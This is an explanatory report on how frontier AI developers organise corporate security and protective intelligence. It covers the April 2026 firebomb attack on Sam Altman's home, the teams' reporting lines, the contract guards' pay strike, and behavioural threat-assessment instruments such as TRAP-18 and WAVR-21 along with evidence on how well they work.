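# Security and threat monitoring at frontier AI developers: what the teams do, whom they report to, and where privacy limits lie

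## What do security teams at AI developers protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), build the most capable AI models. Like many large companies, they employ people to look for signs that someone may harm a chief executive at home, staff in an office or a stranger whom a user describes wanting to kill, or may steal the company's secrets. This work is usually called "security", but it differs a good deal depending on whether the company is watching outsiders, users of its products or its own staff.

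### Outsiders, users and staff

Corporate security is the company function that protects people, buildings and events from physical harm, and it normally handles physical threats from outsiders. Its staff check badges in the lobby and plan the exits for product launches. One branch, executive protection, guards senior staff, and sometimes their families, at home, at work and while traveling. The Wall Street Journal found an online post by a current or former Anthropic security employee, who wrote that the task in 2025 was to protect Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and that it soon expanded to include the founders, other top executives and their families around the world.

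Protective intelligence means collecting and analysing information to identify people who may harm those under protection before they act, whereas guards deal with whoever turns up. Much of this information is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which comes from publicly available sources such as social media, news and public records. For example, if a stranger posts a photograph of an executive's front gate, an analyst might use OSINT, such as the stranger's other posts and any court records, to assess whether the stranger is a threat.

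If the behaviour looks worrying enough, the team opens a file on the stranger as a person of interest, even if nobody suspects a crime. Anthropic has such a process. A spokesman told the Journal that it lets the company catch "escalation patterns early", and that its security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that reached the police. Anthropic is describing its own successes, and it leaves out how many people it tracked who never did anything. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how well the process distinguishes dangerous people from those who are only angry.

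Behavioural threat assessment is a structured judgement, based on a person's conduct and circumstances, of whether that person is moving towards violence. If two men send equally furious emails, an assessor would worry more about the one who has just lost his job, bought a gun and asked a receptionist which days the chief executive comes in.

A trust-and-safety team normally deals with users. It enforces the product's usage rules, in part by reviewing flagged chats. For example, it would handle the case of someone who asks a chatbot how to sneak a knife into a particular school. The possible victim is usually a third party, and the evidence is a private conversation already stored on the company's servers.

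If the reviewers are alarmed enough, they may make a referral, which is a report about a user that the company sends to the police on its own initiative. In the school example, that could mean sending the message and the account details to the local force. The referral threshold is the standard a case must meet before the company reports it. A company might require an identifiable target and a plan that seems imminent, in which case it would not report a vague fantasy of revenge. The threshold became a public question after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, because OpenAI employees had flagged the attacker's chats but the company had not told the police before the attack. In an emergency request, the police ask the company for user data without a court order, on the ground that life is in danger. For example, detectives looking for a kidnapped child might ask who uses an account.

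Insider risk is the danger that a company's own employees or contractors will steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or under pressure. It includes a contractor who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for money, as well as one who does so because someone has threatened relatives abroad. Insider-risk specialists normally handle such cases, often alongside cybersecurity staff and with help from lawyers and human resources. They can see far more of what an employee does than an analyst can see from a stranger's posts, because employees work on the company's devices and carry its badges.

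The categories of threat overlap. A dismissed engineer becomes an outsider who knows the building, and a customer can become a physical threat. According to police records, one customer threatened to bring a pistol to Anthropic's office over a refund.

All this work differs from ordinary cybersecurity, which defends computers, networks and data against intrusion. A cybersecurity analyst mostly wants to know what happened on a machine, and can lock out a hacker without learning who it is. Threat monitoring focuses on a person and what they are likely to do next. Insider-risk work is the closest to cybersecurity because both use the same access logs.

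Reviewing chats for signs of violence is different from the work behind the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish from time to time on hackers, fraudsters and propagandists who misuse their models. Those reports describe how people use the models to target other people's computers, money or opinions, and they help other defenders recognise a technique. A user who seems to be planning to attack a former workplace has no technique worth publishing. If anyone outside the company needs to hear about him, it is the police or the people at that workplace.

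### The attack of 10 April 2026

Physical protection at these companies was growing before the events of April 2026, which gave the industry a clear case of a threat that went beyond online talk. Anthropic's spokesman told the Journal that the company has run round-the-clock security since 2024. More than a quarter of the technology companies in the S&P 500 already disclosed spending on executive protection in 2021, so Dakota Dominguez of JPT Security, a Silicon Valley firm, overstated the change in telling the paper that technology chief executives "definitely did not have security" a few years ago.

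According to an FBI agent's sworn affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. He was carrying more incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Nobody was hurt. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed both incidents to Mission Local (2026) and said the company was assisting the investigation.

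News reports generally put the incidents at the house and the headquarters less than an hour apart. By Villalobos's times, the gap was nearly an hour and a half. That was ample time for guards at one site to warn guards at the other, but Villalobos did not record whether anyone did.

The suspect was a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. The document he carried, according to Villalobos, contained his name, the heading "Your Last Warning", a statement that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The FBI and the San Francisco police contacted people named in the document, but an FBI official said they saw no specific threat to those people, KQED (2026) reported.

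State and federal prosecutors both charged him on 13 April. The state case includes arson charges and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, and carries 19 years to life. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, with a sentence of five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, with up to ten. (Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm.)

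Craig Missakian, the US attorney, said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the man had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. His full remark appears in the US Department of Justice (2026) announcement, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*, quoted him without the "if", which made it sound as though prosecutors had already decided to do so.

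Diamond Ward, the public defender, called the case a "property crime, at best" (WOKV, 2026, *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*) and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's favour. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, answered that the attack was targeted and that the evidence supported the charges.

Much of this dispute is about intent, because attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill. A scorched gate is weak evidence of that intent, particularly as officials had not said whether Altman was at home. A signed statement that the writer had tried to kill him is far stronger evidence, if prosecutors can prove who wrote it and the defendant's mental state does not undermine it.

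He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, the Associated Press reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The two sides then argued over his medical records. According to Courthouse News, a prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report, and Ward replied that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis.

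At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said that the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. These details come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Public reporting on the case appears to stop before the August hearing, so its result is unclear.

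In June, police were trying to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had telephoned the suspect's hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), which drew on reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. The request alone is a weak reason to suspect a conspiracy. The hotel records show that he had been in the city since 6 April, four days before the attack.

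It is unclear whether protective intelligence could have found him in time. KQED reported that in the months beforehand, someone writing under his name had published essays online that described AI as an existential threat and Altman as a pathological liar. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

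An analyst who read all of this on 9 April would have found one harsh critic among many. He differed from the others in the journey, the kerosene and the list of addresses, and there is no sign that the public could have seen any of these beforehand. He apparently emailed a version of the document to people at his former college, but only on the day itself. It is not known whether OpenAI's security staff already had a file on him. Villalobos mentioned none in the affidavit, but an affidavit of this kind contains only what a judge needs to approve an arrest, so the omission is weak evidence that no file existed.

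Within hours of the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker, although executive protection usually favours keeping families out of sight.

### The gunfire two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April, police went to the same neighbourhood after a report of "possible shots fired". According to *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting* (San Francisco Police Department, 2026), a car with two people in it had driven past a residence at around the time of the possible shooting. Investigators traced the car's owner, searched a home and seized three firearms. The statement did not name Altman. The *San Francisco Standard*, which had obtained a police report, connected the incident to him. According to its account, which Fox News (2026) relayed, someone in the car fired a shot from the passenger window near Altman's property,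 guards there heard it, and a camera recorded the number plate.

The evidence suggests that the gunfire was not a second attack, although it came two days after the firebomb and some coverage treated it as one. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was a target. The district attorney's office told KQED that it had no evidence linking the gunfire to the firebomb. Police booked the two occupants for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun so recklessly that someone could get hurt and does not imply that they aimed at anyone.

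Both were still in jail on the afternoon of 13 April, with no court date. Fox News said they had been charged, but the police statement records only a booking, which happens at the jail before prosecutors decide whether to file charges. It is unclear whether prosecutors filed any.

The guards were surely right to treat a gunshot outside that house as an emergency. But unless new evidence appears, a tally of attacks on AI executives should count one attack that weekend, not two. The episode also shows how a coincidence of time and place can make two people look like assassins before anyone knows why they fired.

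### Counting the threats

The volume of online threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to Liferaft, a firm that scans social media and the dark web (sites reachable only with special software) for Fortune 100 companies. Jonathan Graff, its chief executive, told the Journal he was surprised by how quickly the situation had worsened. The volume fell somewhat in June.

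Liferaft sells threat monitoring, so it gains customers when companies feel threatened. The figure could still be accurate, and a firm interested only in frightening its clients probably would not have volunteered the June decline. The larger problem is that the figure is hard to interpret. The Journal published no starting number, and a rise from ten threats to 70 is very different from a rise from 1,000 to 7,000. Nor did it explain what Liferaft counts as a threat, or whether a post that 500 people copy counts once or 500 times. The period also runs from before the attack on Altman's house to after it, so some of the increase may consist of people cheering or arguing about that attack. Finally, the total combines threats against executives with threats against data centres, although anger over a local building project and a wish to kill a chief executive call for different precautions.

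No police force, government agency or university appears to publish an independent count. San Francisco police records that the Journal obtained are the nearest check. They document several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The records make it more likely that the rise was real, because they don't depend on a vendor's software, but they come from one city and can't confirm that it was sevenfold.

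In a Quinnipiac University survey of about 1,400 American adults in March, 55% said that AI was doing more harm than good. That view is too common to help security teams identify people who might become violent.

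## How are the teams organised, and whom do they report to?

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a single department runs the lobby guards, the bodyguards and the analysts who look out for dangerous strangers. The public can trace its reporting line only one or two levels up, and not as far as the chief executive or the board at either company. Most of the evidence comes from job advertisements, which show that a company wanted to fill a post and what it planned for the role, but not whether anyone was hired or whether the structure later changed.

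### OpenAI

OpenAI's Corporate Security department has three divisions, Global Operations, Protection and Special Projects, according to *Corporate Security Program Manager*, an advertisement for a San Francisco post. The program manager would work in Special Projects, write procedures for the whole department and coordinate its contractors. The department also guards data centres, judging by OpenAI's advertisement for a *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead*. It has sought managers abroad too, including a *Security Operations Manager* in Paris who would also cover Brussels and support offices in cities such as Munich and Zurich.

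Corporate Security works closely with the legal, human resources, communications, IT and property departments, but does not necessarily report to any of them. A lawyer who works alongside a security team can advise against opening a file on someone but, unlike a superior, cannot forbid it.

The Global Security Operations Center is the control room. Its staff watch cameras and door alarms, follow alerts about risks to travelling employees, and pass incidents on to people who can deal with them. OpenAI advertised for a manager to lead the center's employees and contractors' staff, and to keep executives informed during incidents.

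Another job advertisement shows the clearest reporting line. OpenAI sought a director of operations for San Francisco who would report directly to the vice-president of Corporate Security. The director would run the company's control room, guards, access rules and emergency planning in the city, and would coordinate protective intelligence and contact with the police for its leaders there. If OpenAI filled the post as advertised, one chain of command is responsible for guarding executives, looking into people who may threaten them and handling at least some of the dealings with police.

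It is less clear who the vice-president is. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security in August 2025. But *Patrick G*, an entry in The Org's online staff directory, describes a different person, a former FBI supervisor who joined OpenAI as vice-president of Corporate Security in 2023 after running the same function at Twitter. The simplest explanation is that Mahairas took over the job and the directory is out of date. Mahairas could also rank above the vice-president, which would add a level to the reporting line.

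Either way, it is unclear whether the vice-president reports to a security chief, another executive or Sam Altman. In 2024 OpenAI's head of security was Matt Knight, who led security, IT and privacy, according to SANS's short biography, *Matt Knight*. Dane Stuckey then joined to work alongside him as chief information security officer, the executive in charge of defending computers and data, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Knight's "security" role could have included physical protection, but the biography doesn't mention Corporate Security, and the arrangement may have changed since.

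OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, but the company's 2024 description gives little reason to think that Corporate Security reports to the committee. When Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, joined it in June 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its job was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions for all the company's projects and operations. That role doesn't involve managing anyone. The announcement presented Nakasone as an expert in cybersecurity and mentioned protecting OpenAI's training supercomputers, model weights and customer data. Read literally, the committee's remit is broad enough to include the protection of Altman's house, and its members may well have discussed the firebomb.

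### Anthropic

Anthropic's counterpart is the Global Safety, Intelligence and Security team, or GSIS. *Head of Protective Services*, an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to run executive protection, places GSIS inside the company's security department and gives it the task of managing physical risks to protect Anthropic's people, assets, operations and reputation. The inclusion of reputation is odd, because a critic can damage a company's reputation without endangering its staff.

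According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, the team's duties are intelligence, protective services, investigations, travel and event security, security operations, workplace health and safety, and crisis management.

Anthropic divides intelligence work between the Protective Intelligence team, which looks at particular people and groups, and an enterprise lead, who would be responsible for what the company calls the organisation-level threat picture, meaning the political, criminal and security conditions in the places where Anthropic operates. Protective Intelligence would handle the case of a man who keeps writing to an executive about her children. The enterprise lead would handle unrest in a country where the company is about to open an office, and might advise postponing the opening.

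The division makes sense because the two jobs need different skills and very different amounts of personal information. Assessing whether a city is safe for a conference, for example, doesn't require reading a stranger's old posts. In practice, though, the jobs will probably overlap, because the enterprise lead would also track crime, activism and insider risk, all of which involve particular people. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, found another GSIS advertisement, for an enterprise intelligence specialist who would do deep research on specific "threats, actors, and events". If both sides of the team can investigate a named person, the safeguards on opening and closing a file need to apply to both, but it is unclear whether they do.

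Some of this was still a plan when Anthropic advertised it, since the company wanted the enterprise lead to build the programme as well as run it. Other parts certainly exist. The manager of Anthropic's operations centre and a security operations manager at the company discussed their daily work in a podcast interview, which Boguslaw drew on.

Anthropic did not say whom either of the senior posts it advertised would report to, so the only known reporting line is from GSIS to the security department. The head of that department may report to Dario Amodei, whom GSIS protects, or to someone between them.

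The executive risk council that Anthropic announced in March 2025 could be one of the missing levels in the reporting line. NBC Los Angeles reported the plan but not who would sit on the council or what it could decide. Such a council could at least require a security chief to explain a decision to several senior people instead of one. However, if its members are executives, as the name suggests, some of them probably have security protection themselves.

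The March 2025 announcement also covered an in-house security team, office sweeps for hidden surveillance devices, and several levels of clearance for staff. The in-house team is probably not the origin of GSIS, because Anthropic was looking for expertise in "advanced persistent threats", the cybersecurity term for skilled, patient hackers who often work for a state. Anthropic's round-the-clock security also predates the announcement.

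Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Advisers don't normally supervise anyone. The company's stock-market listing in November 2026 may matter more for oversight, because US exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. The board could ask that committee to oversee physical security.

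### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and Microsoft and Meta also develop AI alongside many other businesses. The head of an AI lab in these companies is one of many senior managers, and is less likely than Altman or Amodei to have the final say over who runs security. That could make it easier for security staff to refuse a request from the lab, but they would still face the same problem with the parent company's chief executive.

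Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, Constantin wrote, relaying a Financial Times report. This rule is weak evidence about the reporting line, because it is unclear who gives the approval.

### Answering to the people they guard

A security team that reports to the people it protects can find it hard to dismiss their fears. Suppose a chief executive is convinced that a persistent critic is dangerous, but an analyst thinks the critic is merely rude. If the chief executive also controls the department's budget and its head's career, the safe course for the analyst is to open a file on the critic and keep it open. The reporting line adds to a bias towards suspicion that would exist anyway, because missing an attacker could end several careers and watching a harmless person too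 long is unlikely to end any.

The same arrangement can also leave an executive less safe. An executive who tires of living with guards can send them home. It is not known whether Altman asked his security staff before he published the photograph of his family, but a security chief who works for him would have had little power to forbid it.

The arrangement is worst when the executive's conduct is in question. Bodyguards see who visits the executive's house and what happens on business trips. A guard who witnesses an executive harassing an employee needs to be able to report it to someone who does not work under that executive.

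There are still good reasons for security staff to work closely with executives. Bodyguards can't plan a route without the executive's diary, or advise on a house they have never seen. In an emergency, the head of security may need to cancel an appearance at an hour's notice, which is easier with direct access to senior executives. Executives are also more likely to mention a frightening letter, or a stranger at the school gate, to someone they know and trust.

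Companies can place the function elsewhere, and each choice changes which mistakes are likely. If it reports to the general counsel, lawyers would review surveillance early and could stop an unlawful inquiry before it started. But the general counsel represents the company, and legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' communications confidential, can make the files harder for outsiders to obtain later. An operations chief already manages buildings and contractors and will probably run the guards efficiently, but might treat judging whether a person is violent as a routine facilities task.

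A chief risk officer, where a company has one, is better placed to ask whether another bodyguard is worth more than another cybersecurity engineer, but may have no experience of stalkers and would depend heavily on the security team's own account of the danger. A general counsel, an operations chief and a risk officer all normally answer to the chief executive in the end, so moving the security team under any of them would still leave it under the chief executive's authority.

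A reporting line to the board lets an audit committee of independent directors ask how many files the team holds, why it opened them and what the protection costs. The committee can also hear complaints about the chief executive. But it cannot run an incident response in the middle of the night, because directors are part-time and may meet only a few times a year.

Internal auditors often have two reporting lines for this reason. An executive handles their budget and daily work, while the audit committee receives their findings and has a say in whether they keep their jobs. The same design seems to fit protective intelligence best. The security chief would work for an executive day to day, report to independent directors several times a year, and be free to go to them at once if an executive asked for something improper. The case for this design rests on incentives, not on evidence about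 which companies make fewer mistakes. The design would also cost little to adopt and would not slow the guards in an emergency.

### Guards, bodyguards and software on contract

OpenAI and Anthropic hire outside firms for much of their security. The guards at their California offices work for contractors such as Allied Universal, Securitas and GardaWorld (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). Anthropic uses Allied Universal. It also uses at least one outside firm for bodyguards, since its head of protective services would oversee a "vendor executive protection program" alongside the company's own team.

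A company that uses contract guards can direct much of their work but has much less control over the guards themselves. OpenAI's *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View* describes this arrangement at one site, where a contractor manages armed and unarmed guards. OpenAI's manager would set the guards' instructions, train them with practice scenarios and assess their performance, but would have to go through the contractor's supervisors to correct a guard who performs badly.

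The company probably keeps its distance from contract guards deliberately. Under US labour law, a client that controls a contractor's workers too directly can become their joint employer, with a duty to bargain with their union. But the distance makes it harder to oversee work that depends on judgement. The San Francisco director would hold contractors to measurable standards of service, which suit things a client can count, such as how long a guard takes to answer an alarm. It is much harder to write a standard for whether a guard calmed or provoked a confused visitor.

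The control rooms also run on other companies' products. OpenAI's advertisement for an operations-centre manager mentions Genetec's software for door access and video, Everbridge's emergency messaging for staff, and alerts from a travel-risk service. Anthropic pays Samdesk, an alert service, to flag disruptive events nearby, and its enterprise lead would choose and review other intelligence suppliers. A client can't easily notice events that an alert service fails to flag, so it should occasionally test the service against incidents it learned about elsewhere.

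It is unclear where either company keeps its files on persons of interest. Specialist case-management software can record who opened a file, who read it and when it is due for deletion. OpenAI's advertisement also lists Jira, a general task-tracking program, among office software, but that is weak evidence that the team keeps sensitive files there. The choice of software matters for privacy because an outside supplier may hold the data, and its staff may be able to see it.

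### The guards' pay dispute

A pay dispute in 2026 between the guards' union and the contractors showed the limits of AI companies' control over guards they hire by contract. The contractors began talks around April with SEIU-United Service Workers West, which represents about 14,000 security guards in California. The AI companies took no direct part. TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home* pointed out that Anthropic was only a client of one of the employers.

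The figure of 14,000 covers the union's guards across the state, including those at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, hospitals and transport sites, although the headline in The News International suggested that they all worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how many guard AI developers.

Guards in California earned a median of $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for all workers in the state, according to UC Berkeley Labor Center research reported in World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*. About half had health insurance through their employer. According to the union, as reported in Random Length News' *A Fight for Dignity* (2026), the employers first offered a rise of 25 cents in 2027 and nothing for the next three years. By mid-September, the union said, they were offering 65 cents over two years, about 3% of the median wage. The union wanted a path to $30 an hour, family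 health cover and better training.

Anthropic advertised the job of head of protective services at $305,000 to $375,000 a year, while a guard working full time at the median wage would earn about $42,000.

In late August Allied Universal warned Anthropic that its guards might strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco employees to stay at home on Monday the 24th and Tuesday the 25th. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the union, which had not yet called a vote to authorise a strike, was surprised and said it knew of none. Boguslaw presented Anthropic's message to staff as a response to the strike vote, but Maxwell's article appeared on 25 August, eight days before that vote. Unless Anthropic sent a second message, Boguslaw had the order wrong.

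Staying at home was a reasonable precaution because Anthropic's employees had received threats. But the company disrupted two working days because of a strike warning from a contractor that was in a labour dispute, and the strike did not happen. If Anthropic had employed the guards itself, it could have asked them whether they planned to strike.

The guards authorised a strike on 2 September. *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage* (Jones, 2026) reported that about 80 guards and union representatives gathered outside a San Francisco skyscraper, complaining of low pay, poor training and too few staff. The guards walked out on 18 September. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported thousands of strikers across California and 15 contractors and employers in the negotiations. Stand for Security, a union campaign site, described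 a walkout in downtown San Francisco, with Los Angeles to follow, which suggests that fewer guards walked out on the first day.

The union called it a strike over unfair labour practices, not just over pay. It accused employers of bargaining in bad faith, retaliating against guards, surveilling them and interfering with their right to strike. The distinction matters because US law lets employers permanently replace workers who strike only for better pay, but not those who strike over unfair labour practices.

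Some of the complaints bear directly on safety. A night guard at Google's Mountain View campus, who sat on the union's bargaining committee, told World Journal that one or two guards sometimes covered 10 to 15 buildings, and that an intruder had once stolen laptops during a shift change. He had an interest in stressing the shortage, and conditions at OpenAI may differ. The turnover figure is stronger evidence. In 2024, annual turnover among California's guards was 91.6%, so a typical employer had to replace nearly its whole workforce within the year. AI developers may keep their guards longer, but where turnover is high, the guard at the front desk may be too new to have seen a photograph of a person of interest that an analyst sent there.

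News coverage appears to stop soon after the walkout, so it is unclear whether the guards won a new contract or what it pays.

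## How do analysts judge whether a person is dangerous?

Analysts decide whom guards should look out for. Most of their methods come from the U.S. Secret Service, which protects the president. Its guide for police forces, *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), describes the basic sequence as identifying people who may be dangerous, assessing them, and managing the risk they pose. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published their own procedures, but their job advertisements use much of the same vocabulary.

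### One case from start to finish

Suppose an executive at an AI company gets an unsigned email: "You took my idea. On Thursday I stood outside your office and you walked straight past me." It is the third message from that address in a month. None contains a threat, but the executive's assistant is uneasy and forwards all three to the security team.

An analyst checks whether the team already knows the writer, then decides whether to open a case. In one version of a job advertisement for this role, OpenAI refers to investigating people who show a "defined direction of interest" towards its staff, workplaces, events or operations. The Secret Service uses nearly the same test. The email meets this test because the writer describes going to a particular building and seeing a particular person. A post calling the executive a thief would not meet it on its own, but a post that also announces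 a protest is harder to judge.

Next the analyst tries to identify who wrote the emails, perhaps by matching the complaint to a rejected job application. A mistake here can ruin the inquiry, because the analyst may end up investigating someone who was framed. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) gives the example of a threatening letter to a judge, signed with one jail inmate's name, which another inmate may have written to get him into trouble.

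With a name, the analyst can search posts, news and court records. Fein and Vossekuil recommend looking at the original incident, the person's background and present circumstances, any behaviour that resembles preparation for an attack, the motives, and the choice of target. They also tell investigators to confirm important facts independently. In this case, the office cameras should show whether anyone was standing outside on Thursday. Police could interview the man, his relatives and his colleagues. A company can question them too, but they don't have to answer, and a call to his employer could get him fired even if he is harmless.

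The analyst then weighs the findings. OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence & Threat Analyst*, another version of the advertisement, lists credibility, intent, capability and potential severity as the criteria. In this case, the analyst asks whether the man was really there, whether he wants to hurt the executive or only wants an apology, whether he could reach her with a weapon, and how much harm he could do. Capability alone is weak evidence of danger, because tens of millions of people in the country own guns.

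Fein and Vossekuil sensibly suggest that investigators change their starting assumption as the behaviour gets worse. If someone shows only an odd interest in a protected person, the investigator presumes he is harmless and looks for evidence to the contrary. A visit to the target's home or office makes the case more serious. Once he has sought a weapon or breached security, the investigator presumes he is dangerous and looks for evidence that rules it out. The email writer falls in the middle if the cameras confirm his story.

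The team can now just watch for further messages, or it can warn the executive, send the lobby a lookout notice with the man's photograph, contact him, or call the police. Fein and Vossekuil generally favour telling the person about the investigation and that the behaviour must stop, though they warn that an interview can worsen some people's mental state. For the email writer, a lookout notice and one calm reply from a named staff member would probably be enough. If he came back, or posted a picture of a new gun, the team should call the police.

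The analyst sets a date to review the case. Before an investigator closes a case that once seemed serious, Fein and Vossekuil expect the investigator to explain why the person caused concern, document what has changed, and say why the person is unlikely to be a threat in future. Most cases end earlier because the investigator finds no real risk.

### Making a threat and posing one

Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) argued that many people who make threats, for example by shouting that they will kill their boss, do not pose a threat, and that some people who pose a threat never make one. A man who buys a gun and learns where his boss parks poses a threat even if he never tells anyone. Analysts who wait for someone to make a threat can therefore end up watching the wrong people.

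The evidence comes mainly from the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which ran from 1992 to 1997. It examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The targets included presidents, judges, celebrities and business executives. According to Fein and Vossekuil, who worked on the project, none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target or the police. But about two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

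The project also found no useful profile of an attacker. The attackers' ages ranged from 16 to 73, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violent crimes. Almost all had grievances, but so do many people who write angry letters to companies.

These findings show that the absence of a threat should not reassure an analyst, but not that threats are harmless. The project studied only people who attacked or nearly did, so it would have missed someone who sent a threat, got a visit from an agent and gave up. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response may have stopped many such people.

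Attackers' motives may also change over time. *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, published by Ontic, which sells threat-management software, describes a later study of 58 attackers by Molly Amman of the FBI and a colleague. They found almost no desire for fame, which had been one of the main motives in the Secret Service project. An analyst who relied on the older list might have looked for the wrong motives.

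### TRAP-18 and WAVR-21

In a now-closed advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, Anthropic asked for hands-on experience with established methods and named two, TRAP-18 and WAVR-21, though its analysts may not score every case with them. Both are instruments for "structured professional judgement", in which the assessor considers the same list of factors in each case but uses judgement, not a formula, to reach a conclusion.

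TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, is used to assess people who may commit ideological violence, especially alone. The assessor marks 18 indicators as present or absent. Eight are "proximal warning behaviours", which suggest that an attack may be getting closer. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) define all eight in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*. "Pathway" means researching, planning or preparing an attack, "leakage" means telling a third party about an intention to do harm, and "last resort" covers signs that the person feels he must act violently and soon. Another is a direct threat to the target or the police.

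The other ten indicators are "distal characteristics", which usually appear earlier and last longer. They include a personal grievance joined to moral outrage, a belief system that justifies violence, a major career setback and a history of mental disorder. Guldimann and Meloy recommend monitoring the case if only distal characteristics are present. A single proximal behaviour is enough for active management, such as interviews, record checks and safety plans. They add that three distal characteristics together (grievance, ideology, and a hardening of thought and emotion) would probably justify this too.

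The Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk (WAVR-21) is for workplaces and campuses. According to its developers' web page, *WAVR-21*, it also covers outsiders who may harm someone in an organisation. It has 19 items for risk factors, one for things that hold the person back from violence, and one for the effect of the case on the organisation. The assessor marks each item as absent, present or prominent.

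In *Workplace Assessment of Targeted Violence Risk*, Meloy, White and Hart (2013) treat the first five items of the assessment as red flags: a motive for violence, violent fantasies, stated intentions or threats, skill with and access to weapons, and preparation for an attack. Later items include extreme attachment to a job, paranoia, isolation and substance abuse. One item covers whether the organisation or the situation is making violence more likely, for example because a manager keeps humiliating the person.

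The full 2013 version was for mental health professionals with experience of assessing violence, although the developers wrote the current manual with other users in mind. Anthropic asked for a relevant degree and at least eight years' experience, but not a clinical qualification.

### How well the instruments work

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies published up to the end of 2021 and found 13 that examined TRAP-18. Several of these only checked how many of its indicators fitted known terrorists, sometimes in a single case. The table lists the main studies that compared groups, drawing on this review and on Guldimann and Meloy's account.

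| People studied | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 111 lone-actor terrorists in the US and Europe | 67 who carried out attacks, 44 whom the authorities stopped | Five indicators differed, two of them in the wrong direction |
| 58 American anti-government extremists | 30 violent offenders, 28 non-violent | Total score classified 75.9% correctly |
| 56 people with various ideologies | 33 attackers, 23 people of concern who did not attack | Nine indicators differed, two in the wrong direction; total score correlated weakly with violence (0.21) |
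| 80 Islamist extremists | Those who committed violence and those who did not | Total score correlated with violence at 0.64 |
| 44 homeless people with severe mental illness | Two who committed extremist violence, 42 who did not | Both violent people scored above everyone else |

The 75.9% figure means that TRAP-18 misclassified 14 of the 58 extremists. Labeling all of them violent would have been right 52% of the time, so the tool was more accurate than that. Guldimann and Meloy do not report how many of the 14 were missed attackers and how many were false alarms. The perfect result among the homeless people is based on only two violent cases.

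Across the four studies that related total scores to violence, Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For well-established tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, the figure is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. It would be surprising if a newer tool did so much better at predicting a much rarer event, and the study designs are a simpler explanation for the high correlation.

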